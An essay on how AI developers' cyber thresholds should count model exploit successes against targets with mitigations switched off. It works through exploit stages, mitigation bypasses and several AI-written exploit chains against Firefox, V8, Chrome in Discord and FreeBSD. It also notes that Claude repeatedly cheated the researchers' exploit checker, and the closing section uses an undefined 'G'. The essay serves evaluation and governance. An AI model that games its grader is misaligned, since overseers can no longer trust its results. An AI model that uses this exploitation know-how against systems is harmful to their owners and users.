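# How success against unhardened targets should count in AI cyber threshold judgments

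## Exploits, mitigations and the thresholds developers set

Companies that develop large AI models test whether those models can attack computer systems. In one common kind of test, the model receives a program with a flaw and has to write an exploit, which is an input or code that uses the flaw to make the program do something its owner never allowed. The developer compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability it has set in advance in its safety framework and at which it has promised stronger safeguards.

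Many of the test programs lack protections that the same software has on an ordinary user's machine, and readers of the results disagree about how much this matters. Some give successes against these programs much less weight. Others doubt that the missing protections would delay a capable model for long, and a third group would test only software as users run it. Following the disagreement requires a rough understanding of how an exploit works, how the protections interfere with it, and what the thresholds require.

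### From a bug to an exploit

Most of these exploits start from a memory bug. Programs written in C and C++, such as browsers, video decoders and operating-system kernels, manage their own memory. A mistake can make a program write past the end of the memory it has reserved or keep using memory it has already released.

An attacker exploits such a mistake in stages. The first is to find a trigger, an input that makes the mistake happen. The program often crashes, because it tries to access memory it isn't allowed to use and the operating system shuts it down. A crash alone gives the attacker little beyond an outage. The next stage is harder. The attacker shapes the input so that the stray access becomes a controlled read or write, which lets them view or change memory at a chosen place. With enough control over memory, the attacker can make the program run instructions of their choice. This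 is called code execution, and it lets the attacker do anything the program has permission to do.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can get from triggering a bug to running its own code on the target. Its 898 tasks come from real vulnerabilities in widely used open-source programs, the Linux kernel and V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and related browsers. Academic researchers designed the benchmark, and co-authors at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback and helped with access to models. The model works as an agent, which means it can run commands and try things out over many steps. It is given an input that triggers the bug, the source code and a description of the bug, and has to reach code execution. Each target holds a freshly generated secret string, which the agent can read only by running code with privileges it should not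 have. A second AI agent then reviews the record of the attempt to check that the exploit used the intended bug and not an easier one nearby. Other benchmarks, such as ExploitBench, give credit for the stages in between.

The meaning of a success depends on where the test begins and ends. A vulnerability is a zero-day while the software's maintainers do not know about it, and an N-day once someone has disclosed or patched it. ExploitGym's tasks use N-days, and the agent never has to find the bug.

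### What each mitigation blocks

Software makers cannot find every memory bug, so they add mitigations, which leave the bug in place but make it harder to exploit. Each mitigation obstructs a particular step in exploiting the bug.

A stack canary protects the return address, which records where the program should continue after the current function finishes. An attacker who can overflow a nearby buffer could overwrite that address and redirect the program. To detect this, the compiler places a secret value between the buffer and the return address, and the program checks the value before the function returns. An overflow that reaches the return address will normally have changed the secret value, so the program halts. Canaries don't protect against corruption in the heap, a separate region of memory that holds longer-lived data.

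Non-executable memory blocked the simplest way to complete an exploit, which was to send machine code as part of the input and point the program at it. The processor no longer runs anything in regions the system has marked as data. Attackers responded by reusing fragments of the program's existing code, a technique called return-oriented programming.

Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) makes it harder for an attacker to reuse existing code. The system loads code and data at different addresses each time, so an attacker who can redirect the program no longer knows where to send it. The Linux kernel has its own version, KASLR. The attacker normally has to find a leak first, meaning a read that reveals an address. Non-executable memory forces the attacker to reuse existing code, and randomisation hides where that code is. If a tester switches randomisation off, non-executable memory therefore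 becomes much less effective, even though it is still nominally on. This means that the number of mitigations a target retains can be a poor guide to how hard it is to exploit.

Browsers add two more barriers, both called sandboxes. One, the V8 heap sandbox, is inside the JavaScript engine. Without it, objects in the engine's heap would contain raw memory addresses, and an attacker who corrupted an object could point it anywhere in the process. The heap sandbox replaces those addresses with bounded entries in a table, so a corrupted object no longer leads directly to the attacker's chosen address. An attacker can control the heap completely and still need another flaw to get out of it.

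The browser's process sandbox is an outer layer of defense. The browser handles web pages in a separate process, to which the operating system grants very few rights. An attacker who achieves code execution in that process still mostly cannot read the user's files or install software. To get further, the attacker needs a second exploit, against a more privileged part of the browser or against the operating system, and sometimes a third. A full chain is a series of exploits that leads from first contact, such as a visit to a web page, to control of the whole system.

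A target in its standard configuration is software as users run it, with the default mitigations on. An unhardened target is a test program that lacks some or all of its normal mitigations. A bypass is the extra work of making an exploit succeed despite an active mitigation.

Test builders have practical reasons to switch mitigations off. Randomisation can make the same exploit work on one run and fail on the next, which makes grades harder to repeat. A builder may also want to test one skill, such as turning a crash into a controlled write, separately from the skill of bypassing a canary.

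ExploitGym lets testers turn mitigations on or off, so they can run the same vulnerability with and without them. For ordinary programs, the mitigations are canaries and ASLR. For V8 they are ASLR and the heap sandbox, and for the kernel they are KASLR and a setting that controls how much of the kernel an unprivileged process can reach. ExploitGym runs V8 by itself, in a stand-alone shell inside a container, so there is no browser process sandbox to escape. An agent that succeeds with both V8 mitigations on has therefore not broken into Chrome in its standard configuration.

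A test target that lacks a protection is not always easier to attack than real-world software. For the ordinary programs, the same researchers removed the sanitizers, which are debugging aids that abort a program at its first memory violation. Software makers generally leave sanitizers out of the versions they ship, so removing them makes the test more realistic.

### The wording of the thresholds

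Hardening plays its largest part in OpenAI's thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for cybersecurity. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards against severe harm before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them already during development. High means that the model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", and the framework names two ways in which a model could do so. Critical has two alternative conditions. That makes four routes:

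- High, through operations: the model automates "end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets".
- High, through vulnerabilities: the model automates "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities".
- Critical, through exploits: a model with tools finds zero-days and writes working exploits for them, "of all severity levels", in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention".
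- Critical, through strategy: the model devises and carries out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets", with only a high-level goal to start from.

Three of the four routes mention hardening, but the definitions leave open whether default mitigations are enough for a target to count as "reasonably hardened", and what more it needs to count as "hardened" without the qualifier.

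The exploit route to Critical also requires "many" systems, so on a plain reading, a single chain against one well-protected browser would not satisfy it. The words "without human intervention" seem to exclude a run in which a person gives the model the bug, and every ExploitGym task begins that way. An ExploitGym success would therefore fall short of this route even with all the mitigations on.

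The vulnerability route to High has no hardening condition at all. It does have the phrase "operationally relevant", and here two readings are possible. On one, a vulnerability is relevant if it sits in software that people depend on, and a model that exploits it in a stripped-down copy has done what the text describes. On the other, exploitation counts only if it would work in an actual operation, which brings the default mitigations back in without naming them. The second reading seems the more natural one to me​—

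though the wording allows either.

OpenAI's own paraphrases differ somewhat from its threshold definitions. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) describes High as the level at which models can develop working zero-day remote exploits "against well-defended systems", or can meaningfully assist with stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants. "Well-defended" doesn't appear in the threshold definitions. Compared with the vulnerability route in the definition of High, the paraphrase is stricter about the target, but "meaningfully assist" is much looser than "automate". *Path to Astra* (2026), which announced that OpenAI's model Astra had reached Critical, repeats the formal definition of that level but also summarises it as exploiting flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". That summary would allow a person to guide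 some of the steps, which the definition rules out.

OpenAI has committed to publishing the scope of its testing and its capability evaluations, with possible redactions, but not how it configures the targets. The Astra announcement refers to expert tests on "a hardened browser and operating system" but does not name the products or the mitigations that were enabled, so outsiders cannot check how hardened the targets were.

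These texts may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework. On September 1, however, OpenAI still applied the 2025 definition of Critical to Astra. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, carries over High and Critical almost unchanged as Tiers 2 and 3. One of the examples it adds for Tier 3 is "resilience and adaptation to hardened security defenses", which comes closer than the definition does to describing bypass as part of the required ability.

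Other developers are also vague about hardening. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares the thresholds of six member companies as they stood in January 2026. The Forum found that most concern a model that either enables people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks or carries out whole attacks by itself. Several also require a well-protected target, but the Forum saw "limited consensus" on what good protection consists of. Meta came closest to defining it. Its first cyber threshold covers the automated compromise of a company-sized network that follows best practices, such as full patching and multi-factor login. These examples describe a well-run network but don't specify which memory protections a test program should have.

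Google DeepMind's threshold in the same comparison, cyber uplift level 1, has no hardening condition. A model reaches it by giving enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The hardness of a test target matters only indirectly. An exploit that fails against default mitigations adds little expected harm if the likely victims run their software with those mitigations, but it might add a lot if many of them run old or badly configured systems. The Forum's comparison does not cover how Google DeepMind configures its test targets.

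The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, has no cyber threshold to compare. Two of its four capability thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, and the others concern misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and the automation of research. The policy therefore contains no hardening condition for cyber and no rule on how to configure or describe cyber test targets. The Forum's table does have a Cyber Operations entry for Anthropic, which covers significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated destructive attacks and gives the discovery of "novel zero-day exploit chains" as one example. That entry was soon out of date, because the Forum published on February 13 and Anthropic (2026) dates its comprehensive rewrite of the policy to February 24.

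According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's generally available models block most cyber work, and security professionals who pass its vetting can apply for one of three tiers of freer access. Anthropic also leaves legal definitions of catastrophic risk, such as the one in California's SB 53, to separate compliance documents. But its *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no cyber threshold for judging an exploit result from an Anthropic model. Such a result bears on Anthropic's public claims about what the model can do, and readers who want a threshold usually have to use one from elsewhere.

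### Ruling in and ruling out

Ruling a threshold in means concluding that a model has crossed it, and ruling it out means concluding that the model has not. A wide range of possible evidence supports neither conclusion, and a test that is useful for reaching one may be useless for reaching the other.

If a model fails an easy test after a serious attempt to get its best performance, it probably also lacks the harder ability that the threshold describes. Passing mainly shows that a harder test is necessary, because a test can establish that a model has reached a threshold only if models below that threshold would fail it. OpenAI accepts in its governance framework that some evaluations can help to rule a threshold out, but that passing them "does not establish that the threshold has actually been reached".

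Success on a hard test is informative, but failure may reflect poor tools, too little time or clumsy instructions. For this reason OpenAI treats any one-time test of a model as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model might do in other hands. Its automated evaluations have pre-set scores that indicate a model may have reached a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group then reviews the results, can ask for deeper work such as expert testing, and judges on all the evidence. The Frontier Model Forum likewise recommends cumulative evidence because it considers a single evaluation unlikely to be decisive, but it concedes that nobody yet knows which combination would be enough.

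A model that cannot exploit a program with its mitigations off is unlikely to exploit it with them on, so failures against unhardened targets help rule out a capability threshold. Successes remove that argument, which can have practical consequences. OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule the threshold out, even without direct evidence that they had crossed it. It announced stricter controls on that basis in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), 25 days before it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

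Ruling out that a model has reached a threshold also gets harder as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote about a threshold for automated AI research that confident ruling out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. Cyber tests can present the same problem. Once a model passes the easy ones, a developer who wants to say it is below the threshold has to argue from the differences between the tests and the threshold. If the threshold specifies hardened targets, the absence of mitigations in a test is one such difference. Whether it supports the developer's argument depends on how much of the work of building an exploit is bypassing those mitigations.

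## Why some discount success against unhardened targets

People who discount success against unhardened targets argue that a threshold about hardened systems covers a whole sequence of steps, including bypassing the mitigations. To take over a computer through a well-protected browser, for example, an attacker has to turn a bug into code execution and then escape the sandbox. A model that has only attacked targets without a sandbox has shown just part of the required ability, however many times it has succeeded.

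A model's chance of completing an exploit against a hardened target is p × q, where p is its chance of exploiting the target with mitigations off and q is its chance of then getting past the mitigations as well. A test on an unhardened target measures only p. If p is 90% and q is 1%, the model completes fewer than one attack in a hundred. With the same time, tools and help, the model's success rate against the hardened target can't be higher than p. But p sets no minimum, because q could be zero, and showing that a model has reached the threshold requires a minimum.

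The hardening condition also fits the harm behind OpenAI's Critical level. Its Preparedness Framework justifies that level by warning that "end-to-end exploits for all software" could let a single actor hack military or industrial systems. An exploit that a sandbox would stop doesn't pose that danger by itself. The framework also commits OpenAI to halting further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, so a mistaken finding could halt development needlessly. OpenAI wants evaluations with "high precision and high recall", meaning few false alarms and few misses. Giving full weight to success against stripped-down targets would produce more false alarms.

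OpenAI's definition of High gives the argument less support. Its vulnerability route doesn't mention hardening, and the harm OpenAI associates with High is more attacks of the kinds that already happen. An exploit that works only on poorly protected machines could add to the number of those attacks.

### Anthropic's Firefox study

Anthropic's work on Firefox in early 2026 shows how far apart the steps can be. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) first had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 look for bugs. The model could reproduce a high percentage of old Firefox vulnerabilities, but some may have been in its training data, so the researchers asked it for new ones in the current version. After twenty minutes it reported a bug in the browser's JavaScript engine called a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has released.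 While the team checked and filed that report, the model found fifty more inputs that caused crashes. The researchers eventually scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files and sent 112 reports to Mozilla, which develops Firefox.

Over two weeks, Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox, all of which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025. The other 90 reports concerned less sensitive bugs, according to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*. Some of the lower-severity findings overlapped with what is usually caught by fuzzing, an automated technique that feeds a program huge numbers of unexpected inputs. But the model also found kinds of logic error that fuzzers had missed.

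This half of the study should count in full, because the bugs were in current, heavily reviewed software that hundreds of millions of people use, and mitigations don't remove bugs.

The researchers then gave Opus 4.6 the vulnerabilities they had submitted and asked it to exploit them. To succeed, it had to read a file on the target system and write its contents elsewhere, which the JavaScript engine should never allow. They ran the test several hundred times for about $4,000, and the model produced a working exploit in two cases. Ben Asher and colleagues concluded that Claude was much better at finding bugs than at exploiting them, and that finding one cost about a tenth as much as exploiting it.

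Claude's target was much easier than Firefox. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* that it was a stripped-down shell that runs Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser. The shell resembled the process that handles web pages, but had no process sandbox. Claude had a virtual machine and a program that checked whether each exploit worked, and the researchers had to tighten the checker several times because Claude kept finding ways to cheat it. They ran about 350 attempts, using different hints to point Claude to different pieces of code.

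The team studied one of the two successes in detail. It used an error at the boundary between JavaScript and WebAssembly, a format for running compiled code in the browser. The engine failed to check that two functions used the same type for the data passing between them. The model used this to make the engine treat a number as a memory address, then gained control of the process's memory. The crashing input it started from already achieved most of the first stage. Ben Asher and colleagues suspected that this bug was easier than the others because it required neither sophisticated manipulation of the heap nor "chaining of multiple exploits to bypass other mitigations". If they are right, the model succeeded partly because this bug did not require the kind of work that a hardened target does.

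Ben Asher and colleagues called the exploits "crude" and wrote that they worked only in the test environment, from which the team had removed some of a modern browser's security features, most importantly the sandbox. They concluded that Firefox's layered defenses would have stopped these particular exploits, and the company did not present the result as an attack on Firefox.

They also called the result "concerning". Flaws that let an attacker escape the sandbox are "not unheard of", and Claude's exploit is "one necessary component of an end-to-end exploit". Ben Asher and colleagues described it as an early warning sign in the companion article. Five other Claude models, including Opus 4.5 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6, had failed the same test, so Opus 4.6's success was new even on the easier target.

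These two judgments are compatible. Most full chains against a browser require code execution inside the page-handling process, so a model that gains this ability has removed one obstacle. But that ability alone isn't enough, so the Firefox result doesn't show that the model would complete a chain. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold to apply here. The result falls short of OpenAI's exploit route to Critical because the sandbox was missing, only one browser engine was tested, the model succeeded in only two cases, and the hints make it doubtful that it worked "without human intervention".

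### GPT-5.4 and the V8 engine

The Firefox study does not show what would have happened with the sandbox in place. Wang and colleagues came closer to answering that kind of question in ExploitGym, because they could give a model the same bug again with the mitigations on. They describe one such case in detail, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 attacked a flaw in one of V8's compilers.

The agent received a brief description and a five-line input that triggered the bug. ClusterFuzz, Google's automated fuzzing system, had reported the bug in October 2025, after GPT-5.4's training cut-off. The input crashed only the debug build, a version with extra internal checks for developers. On the release build, it produced a harmless error message. The agent had to work out that the real cause was the kind of object the compiler was handling, then build a new input that made the release build read beyond the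 end of an object.

The agent needed several more stages to get from there to code execution. It arranged the heap so that the stray read revealed useful addresses. It then forged a string object whose contents appeared to be at any address the agent chose, which let it read any of the process's memory. It used what it read to calculate where the system's library functions were, then redirected an ordinary call so that the program ran a privileged helper and printed the secret.

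Wang and colleagues had switched off address randomisation and the V8 heap sandbox for this run. When they turned the mitigations back on, GPT-5.4 no longer achieved code execution. Randomisation prevented it from working out addresses reliably, and the sandboxing blocked the forged object and the redirected call, the last two stages of the exploit. The researchers also list the browser's outer process sandbox among the defences they restored, but ExploitGym's V8 target is a stand-alone shell with switches only for the other two. Randomisation and the heap sandbox were therefore probably enough to stop the model.

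Randomisation mostly gives the attacker an extra task, and much of the original plan may still work if they can leak fresh addresses on each run. The heap sandbox disrupts the exploit more, because the forged object was useful only while it could point anywhere in the process. With the sandbox on, the attacker needs another weakness to escape it and has to redesign the later stages around whatever access that weakness provides.

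A bypass can force the attacker to write a different exploit from the middle onwards, and mitigations can change which bugs are worth using and which earlier steps are useful. This makes the discount harder to calculate than p × q, which treats the bypass as a separate stage after a finished exploit. A developer can't simply add the estimated effort of a bypass to a success on an unhardened target.

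This was one bug, but the result was typical of GPT-5.4, whose 15 V8 exploits all failed when the mitigations were turned back on. Other tests from the same period also suggest that escaping the heap sandbox is a separate difficulty. *ExploitBench* (2026), by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, tests models on 41 past V8 bugs with every default mitigation on. Most public models that made progress got no further than the engine. The exception, GPT-5.5, ran code of its choice on only one bug, and only when using its developer's own agent software.

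Opus 4.6, the model from the Firefox study, also took the ExploitBench test. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, report in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that earlier Claude models made no progress on building the parts of an exploit inside the heap sandbox. Opus 4.6 made some progress but never reached code execution. They call escaping the sandbox "the next capability cliff", and only Claude Mythos Preview, a later and stronger model, could do it reliably. The Firefox test lacked a different barrier, the outer process sandbox. Still, Opus 4.6 had learned to build parts of an exploit inside a sandbox without learning to escape it, as the argument for the discount predicts.

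### Why the discount cannot rule a model out

These arguments support the conclusion that if a threshold requires hardened targets and a model has beaten only unhardened ones, the developer has not established that the model meets the definition. They don't show that the model is below the threshold. That would require evidence that the model can't bypass the mitigations, and a test without mitigations doesn't test that ability.

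In the Firefox study, for example, Ben Asher and colleagues wrote that Claude "isn't yet writing 'full-chain' exploits", but their test couldn't have produced one because it had no sandbox to escape. The low success rate is a better reason to believe them. Opus 4.6 rarely succeeded even without a sandbox, and attacking a target with one includes most of the same work. Cheng and colleagues later made the same point when they wrote that February's strongest models "could only barely develop exploits" with most defenses disabled. If Opus 4.6 had succeeded in nine attempts out of ten, the missing sandbox would have given no reason to think the model couldn't escape one.

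GPT-5.4 did try and fail, which is better evidence. But Wang and colleagues gave each model a single attempt of limited length at each task, with one set of instructions and no specialised tools for analysing vulnerabilities. They acknowledge that more attempts or resources might raise the success rates. Their explanation of the failure shows that the mitigations blocked the exploit GPT-5.4 had already written, but not whether the model could have found another with more time. They warn against treating present limits as "durable safety guarantees".

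A person can also supply what the model lacks. A researcher at the security company Hacktron spent about 20 hours over a week, and $2,283 on model use, guiding Claude Opus, mostly version 4.6, through an attack on the outdated copy of Chrome inside the chat application Discord. The researcher stopped stalled sessions, chose the bug after the model had failed to recognise it as the easier one, and picked an already disclosed flaw to escape the V8 heap sandbox. Claude wrote the code, and the finished exploit chain launched a program on the researcher's own machine. With this help, Opus 4.6 got past a barrier that had stopped it in ExploitBench.

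The same experiment also gives some support to the discount. By the researcher's count, a full chain needs three bugs in an application that has the process sandbox but only two in Discord, whose main window lacks it. An attacker would also need a flaw in Discord's website to deliver the exploit. The researcher thought the third bug was feasible for applications with the sandbox, but ran out of patience with guiding the model and didn't attempt it.

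How much the human help matters depends on the threshold. The exploit route to Critical excludes human intervention, so the Discord chain would not qualify even if the target had been well protected. Human help does not rule out a result under a threshold that concerns how much a model helps an attacker, such as Google DeepMind's. An expert who already has a sandbox escape may need only the part that Opus 4.6 could sometimes write.

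A developer can act on such a result without concluding that the model has crossed a threshold. If a model seems likely to cross one, OpenAI has committed to start work on safeguards before it makes a formal determination. Success against unhardened targets can reasonably trigger that preparation. Similarly, Ben Asher and colleagues thought the gap between finding and exploiting bugs was unlikely to last very long, and wrote that Anthropic would have to consider additional safeguards if a future model closed it.

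Less than eight months later, a newer model had completed the missing step. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attack chains built by an unreleased internal model, including one that runs code through Chrome after a single click. *Claude Builds Five Exploit Chains Across Major Platforms* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the exploits escaped Chrome's sandbox. Because they came from a different model, they are not evidence that Opus 4.6 could have escaped Firefox's sandbox in March. But a developer who had discounted the March result would have needed a new test, with the sandbox on, before drawing the same conclusion about the newer model.

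## Why others distrust the discount

Critics object mainly when a developer goes from discounting success against unhardened targets to declaring the model below the threshold. They can agree that removing a sandbox makes a test much easier and still think the developer has no good grounds for skipping the stronger safeguards. Nobody has checked whether the model can bypass the missing mitigation, an attacker might get the bypass from somewhere else, and some software in everyday use lacks the mitigation too. Safeguards also take time to build, so a developer that waits for proof may start too late.

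### Who has to prove what

Suppose a model exploits a browser engine in nine out of ten attempts with the sandbox removed, and nobody repeats the test with the sandbox on. If the developer then judges the model to be below the threshold, it is assuming that the sandbox would usually stop the model. Critics think the developer should have to defend that assumption.

They put the burden there because of what happens if the developer is wrong. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, a model that has reached none of the listed capability levels counts as an acceptable risk for further development and deployment. If that judgment is mistaken, attackers may be using the model before anyone notices. If the developer instead wrongly declines to judge a model below the threshold, it loses time and some legitimate users lose access. The developer also usually chose the test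 and has a commercial interest in the answer.

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices on the website AI Lab Watch, reviewed the evidence OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published to support their claims that their models were not too dangerous. He found that the companies usually reported test results without explaining why those results indicated safety, or what results would have changed their minds.

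OpenAI's cyber argument relied partly on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI wrote that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at the professional level, but its Deep Research system had solved 70% of the professional-level challenges, and the company did not say what score would have been sufficient. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 solved two of four network challenges, up from none for the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7. On three larger simulated networks, it reported only that Opus 4 generally did better than Sonnet 3.7, which had already passed two of them. Anthropic still considered dangerous capabilities ruled out. Stein-Perlman thought Google DeepMind's cyber scores were low enough to make its conclusion plausible, but that company did not give its thresholds either.

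He also argued that the companies often failed to bring out their models' best performance. Google DeepMind's score on a test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. Anyone scoring a model on an exploit test such as ExploitGym must also choose whether to allow several attempts.

Stein-Perlman's complaint also applies to missing mitigations, though he did not discuss them. "The sandbox was off" is also an incomplete explanation, because the developer still has to say why it thinks the sandbox would have stopped the model and what result would change its mind.

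Stein-Perlman's review covers reports from the first half of 2025, and some later ones are better. In their 2026 report on the Firefox study, Ben Asher and colleagues gave the number of attempts and successes, named the most important missing protection, and described a development that would make Anthropic consider more safeguards. When OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, it tightened its controls rather than treating its uncertainty as a reason to call the model safe. But its later announcement did not name the hardened test targets, which is part of the problem he described.

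European regulators now ask for much of what he found missing. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI, agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model covered by its safety rules. The report must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also explain how the company ran its tests and include at least five random samples from each relevant test. A regulator could therefore find out that a target had no sandbox even if the public could not. The Commission was due to begin enforcing the underlying rules in August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

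How much proof to demand is a harder question. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that its models lacked the abilities needed for scheming, meaning secretly working against their developers. The reviewers concluded that behavioural tests alone cannot give enough assurance for a high-stakes deployment decision. Applying that standard strictly to cyber would make it nearly impossible to conclude that a model is below a threshold, because no set of tests covers every instruction, tool and budget an attacker might use.

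A more practical standard would require evidence about the particular step in dispute. The developer could turn the mitigations on, give skilled testers and the model plenty of time, and report how far they got. It could also show that the model rarely succeeds even with the mitigations off. If it has done neither, the model's status is undetermined, because an untested bypass doesn't show whether the model has crossed the threshold. A framework needs a rule for undetermined cases, and critics of the discount want that rule to favour caution.

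### Steps a person can supply

An attacker does not have to get every step from the model. In the Discord experiment described in Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* (2026), Claude lacked a way out of the V8 heap sandbox, and a researcher supplied one.

The researcher never opened a debugger and did not explain V8 or exploitation techniques to the model. Claude went through 27 failed approaches over 22 sessions before it had a working chain. After the researcher pointed it to a suitable bug, Claude took about a day to turn the bug's published fix into control over V8's heap. Claude then combined its own exploit with a heap sandbox bypass from the public bug tracker for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome.

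A test with the heap sandbox off would have measured roughly the part that Claude did before the bypass. A developer applying the discount would have given success on that test little weight, even though the bypass needed for this target was public.

The target, Discord, also contained Chrome 138, which was nine major versions behind the current release, and Google had already fixed the first bug in version 147. Someone attacking an up-to-date browser would need flaws that Google had not yet fixed, which are much scarcer. The experiment is therefore good evidence about out-of-date software but weak evidence about hardened targets, at least if "hardened" includes prompt patching.

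But out-of-date software is common. The researcher checked five desktop applications with a built-in copy of Chrome, including Slack and Anthropic's own Claude Desktop, and all five were behind the current version. Four of them did have the process sandbox, but Hacktron reports that sandbox escapes that still worked on those copies were also public. The researcher was about 60% confident that a person could take over Claude Desktop with a few thousand dollars and enough patience, but nobody tested this.

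In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares a harmful outcome to a gate at the top of a ladder. Attackers already have some of the rungs, such as expertise, money or access, and a model may add some of the missing ones. The same model can therefore be far more dangerous in one attacker's hands than in another's. Musheno recommends that evaluators specify the attacker, the bottleneck the model removes and the human help still needed.

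A criminal group that already has a sandbox escape could pair it with one browser engine exploit after another. A model that writes those exploits cheaply would keep the escape useful even as the browser's developers fix engine bugs, so a test without the sandbox measures the ability this group needs from the model.

However, an expert can supply the missing step for almost any model, even a weak one, so the possibility of such help does not show that the model contributes much. Hacktron had published exploits for the same kind of application in 2022, and choosing a usable bypass from a bug tracker takes knowledge that most people lack. The experiment had no comparison with an expert working alone, so it is hard to tell how much work Claude saved. A threshold based on how much a model helps its users depends on that amount.

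### Software that ships without the mitigations

Some deployed systems lack the mitigation that test builders switch off. Discord's main window, for example, has no process sandbox, so an attacker who practised without one is at no disadvantage there. When a test target and a deployed system lack the same mitigation, its absence from the test is no reason to discount a success.

In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) give the larger example of FreeBSD, an open-source operating system that "ships without stack canaries and without KASLR by default". They write that exploiting it therefore takes little more than a usable memory bug. FreeBSD is not an obscure target, since Sony built the PlayStation on it, according to the security company Praetorian.

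The exploit they have in mind comes from Calif's *MAD Bugs*. In March 2026, FreeBSD published an advisory about a kernel flaw that an attacker could reach over the network. Three days later Calif, another security company, asked Claude to write an exploit. Claude delivered one after about eight hours, having spent roughly four of them working. The person who asked was away from the keyboard for much of the time. The exploit gave full control of the machine. Claude also wrote a second one using a different strategy, and both worked on the first try.

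Bajaj and colleagues are only partly right about the defaults. According to *mitigations(7)*, FreeBSD's manual page on the system's protections, the default build does include canaries in the kernel, but with a weaker compiler option than the one for other programs. According to *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN*, Anthropic's report on the flaw, this did not help because the attacker overflows an array of integers, and the weaker option adds no canary for that kind of array. The manual describes randomisation for ordinary processes but lists none for the kernel (KASLR), so it does not support Praetorian's claim that KASLR is among FreeBSD's baseline mitigations.

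The kernel had canaries, but none where one was needed to stop this attack. It also had other protections, including processor features that keep the kernel from running code in an ordinary program's memory. A list of the mitigations the system shipped with would have been misleading in either direction.

FreeBSD with its default settings is in its standard configuration under the definitions used for test targets, so an exploit against it needs no discount for missing mitigations. The exploit may still not meet a threshold that specifies hardened targets, because a standard configuration is not necessarily a hardened one. A developer could reasonably set the FreeBSD result aside under OpenAI's exploit route to Critical, but the result counts in full under the vulnerability route to High if the flaw is operationally relevant. A remotely exploitable flaw in the kernel of a widely used operating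 system seems a fair candidate. However, this route also covers discovery, which the result did not test because Calif gave Claude a flaw that was already public.

Bajaj and colleagues contrast FreeBSD with their experience with a hardened Linux kernel. They had found a race condition, a flaw that appears only when two operations overlap with particular timing, and had Claude Opus 4.6 work on an exploit using public and private techniques they had collected. The flaw made the kernel free the same memory twice, but a hardening check in the kernel detected this and killed the process before the agent could use the memory.

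The agent spent two days trying to get around the check and failed. A human expert then worked out how to delay the second release by using an unrelated part of the kernel, and the researchers corrected the agent's choice of memory to reuse. The agent then finished the exploit on a modern Linux system with KASLR and several other protections on. The exploit won a $10,000 bounty from Google. Bajaj and colleagues concluded that complex flaws in a hardened Linux kernel still require human expertise at critical steps.

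This supports the discount, because a mitigation caused the agent's two-day failure. But the comparison with FreeBSD is loose. A plain overflow is much easier to exploit than a race condition, so hardening explains only some of the difference between succeeding in four hours and failing after two days. The Linux result also comes from one flaw and a general-purpose model released in early 2026. Once a person had solved one problem, KASLR did not stop the agent, which suggests that the mitigations people usually name are not always the ones that hold a model back.

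The argument from deployed systems therefore depends on how closely the test matches the system. A test against V8 without its heap sandbox does not represent Discord, which lacks the process sandbox but still has the heap sandbox. A developer applying a test result to weakly protected software has to show that the software lacks the same protections as the test target and that enough people depend on it for the harm to be severe.

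### The time it takes to build safeguards

A developer may be right to place its current model below a threshold and still be wrong to put off building safeguards. If it starts only when a model beats a hardened target, the safeguards will be late by however long they take to build and check, unless it holds the model back for that long. To avoid the delay, it has to start at least that long before one of its models can complete the missing step. It does not know in advance when that will be, so it has to allow some margin.

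For Anthropic, G was less than eight months, measured from the Firefox study to the chain through Chrome. A developer in the same position that needed six months for its safeguards would have had to start work on them within about two months of the Firefox result.

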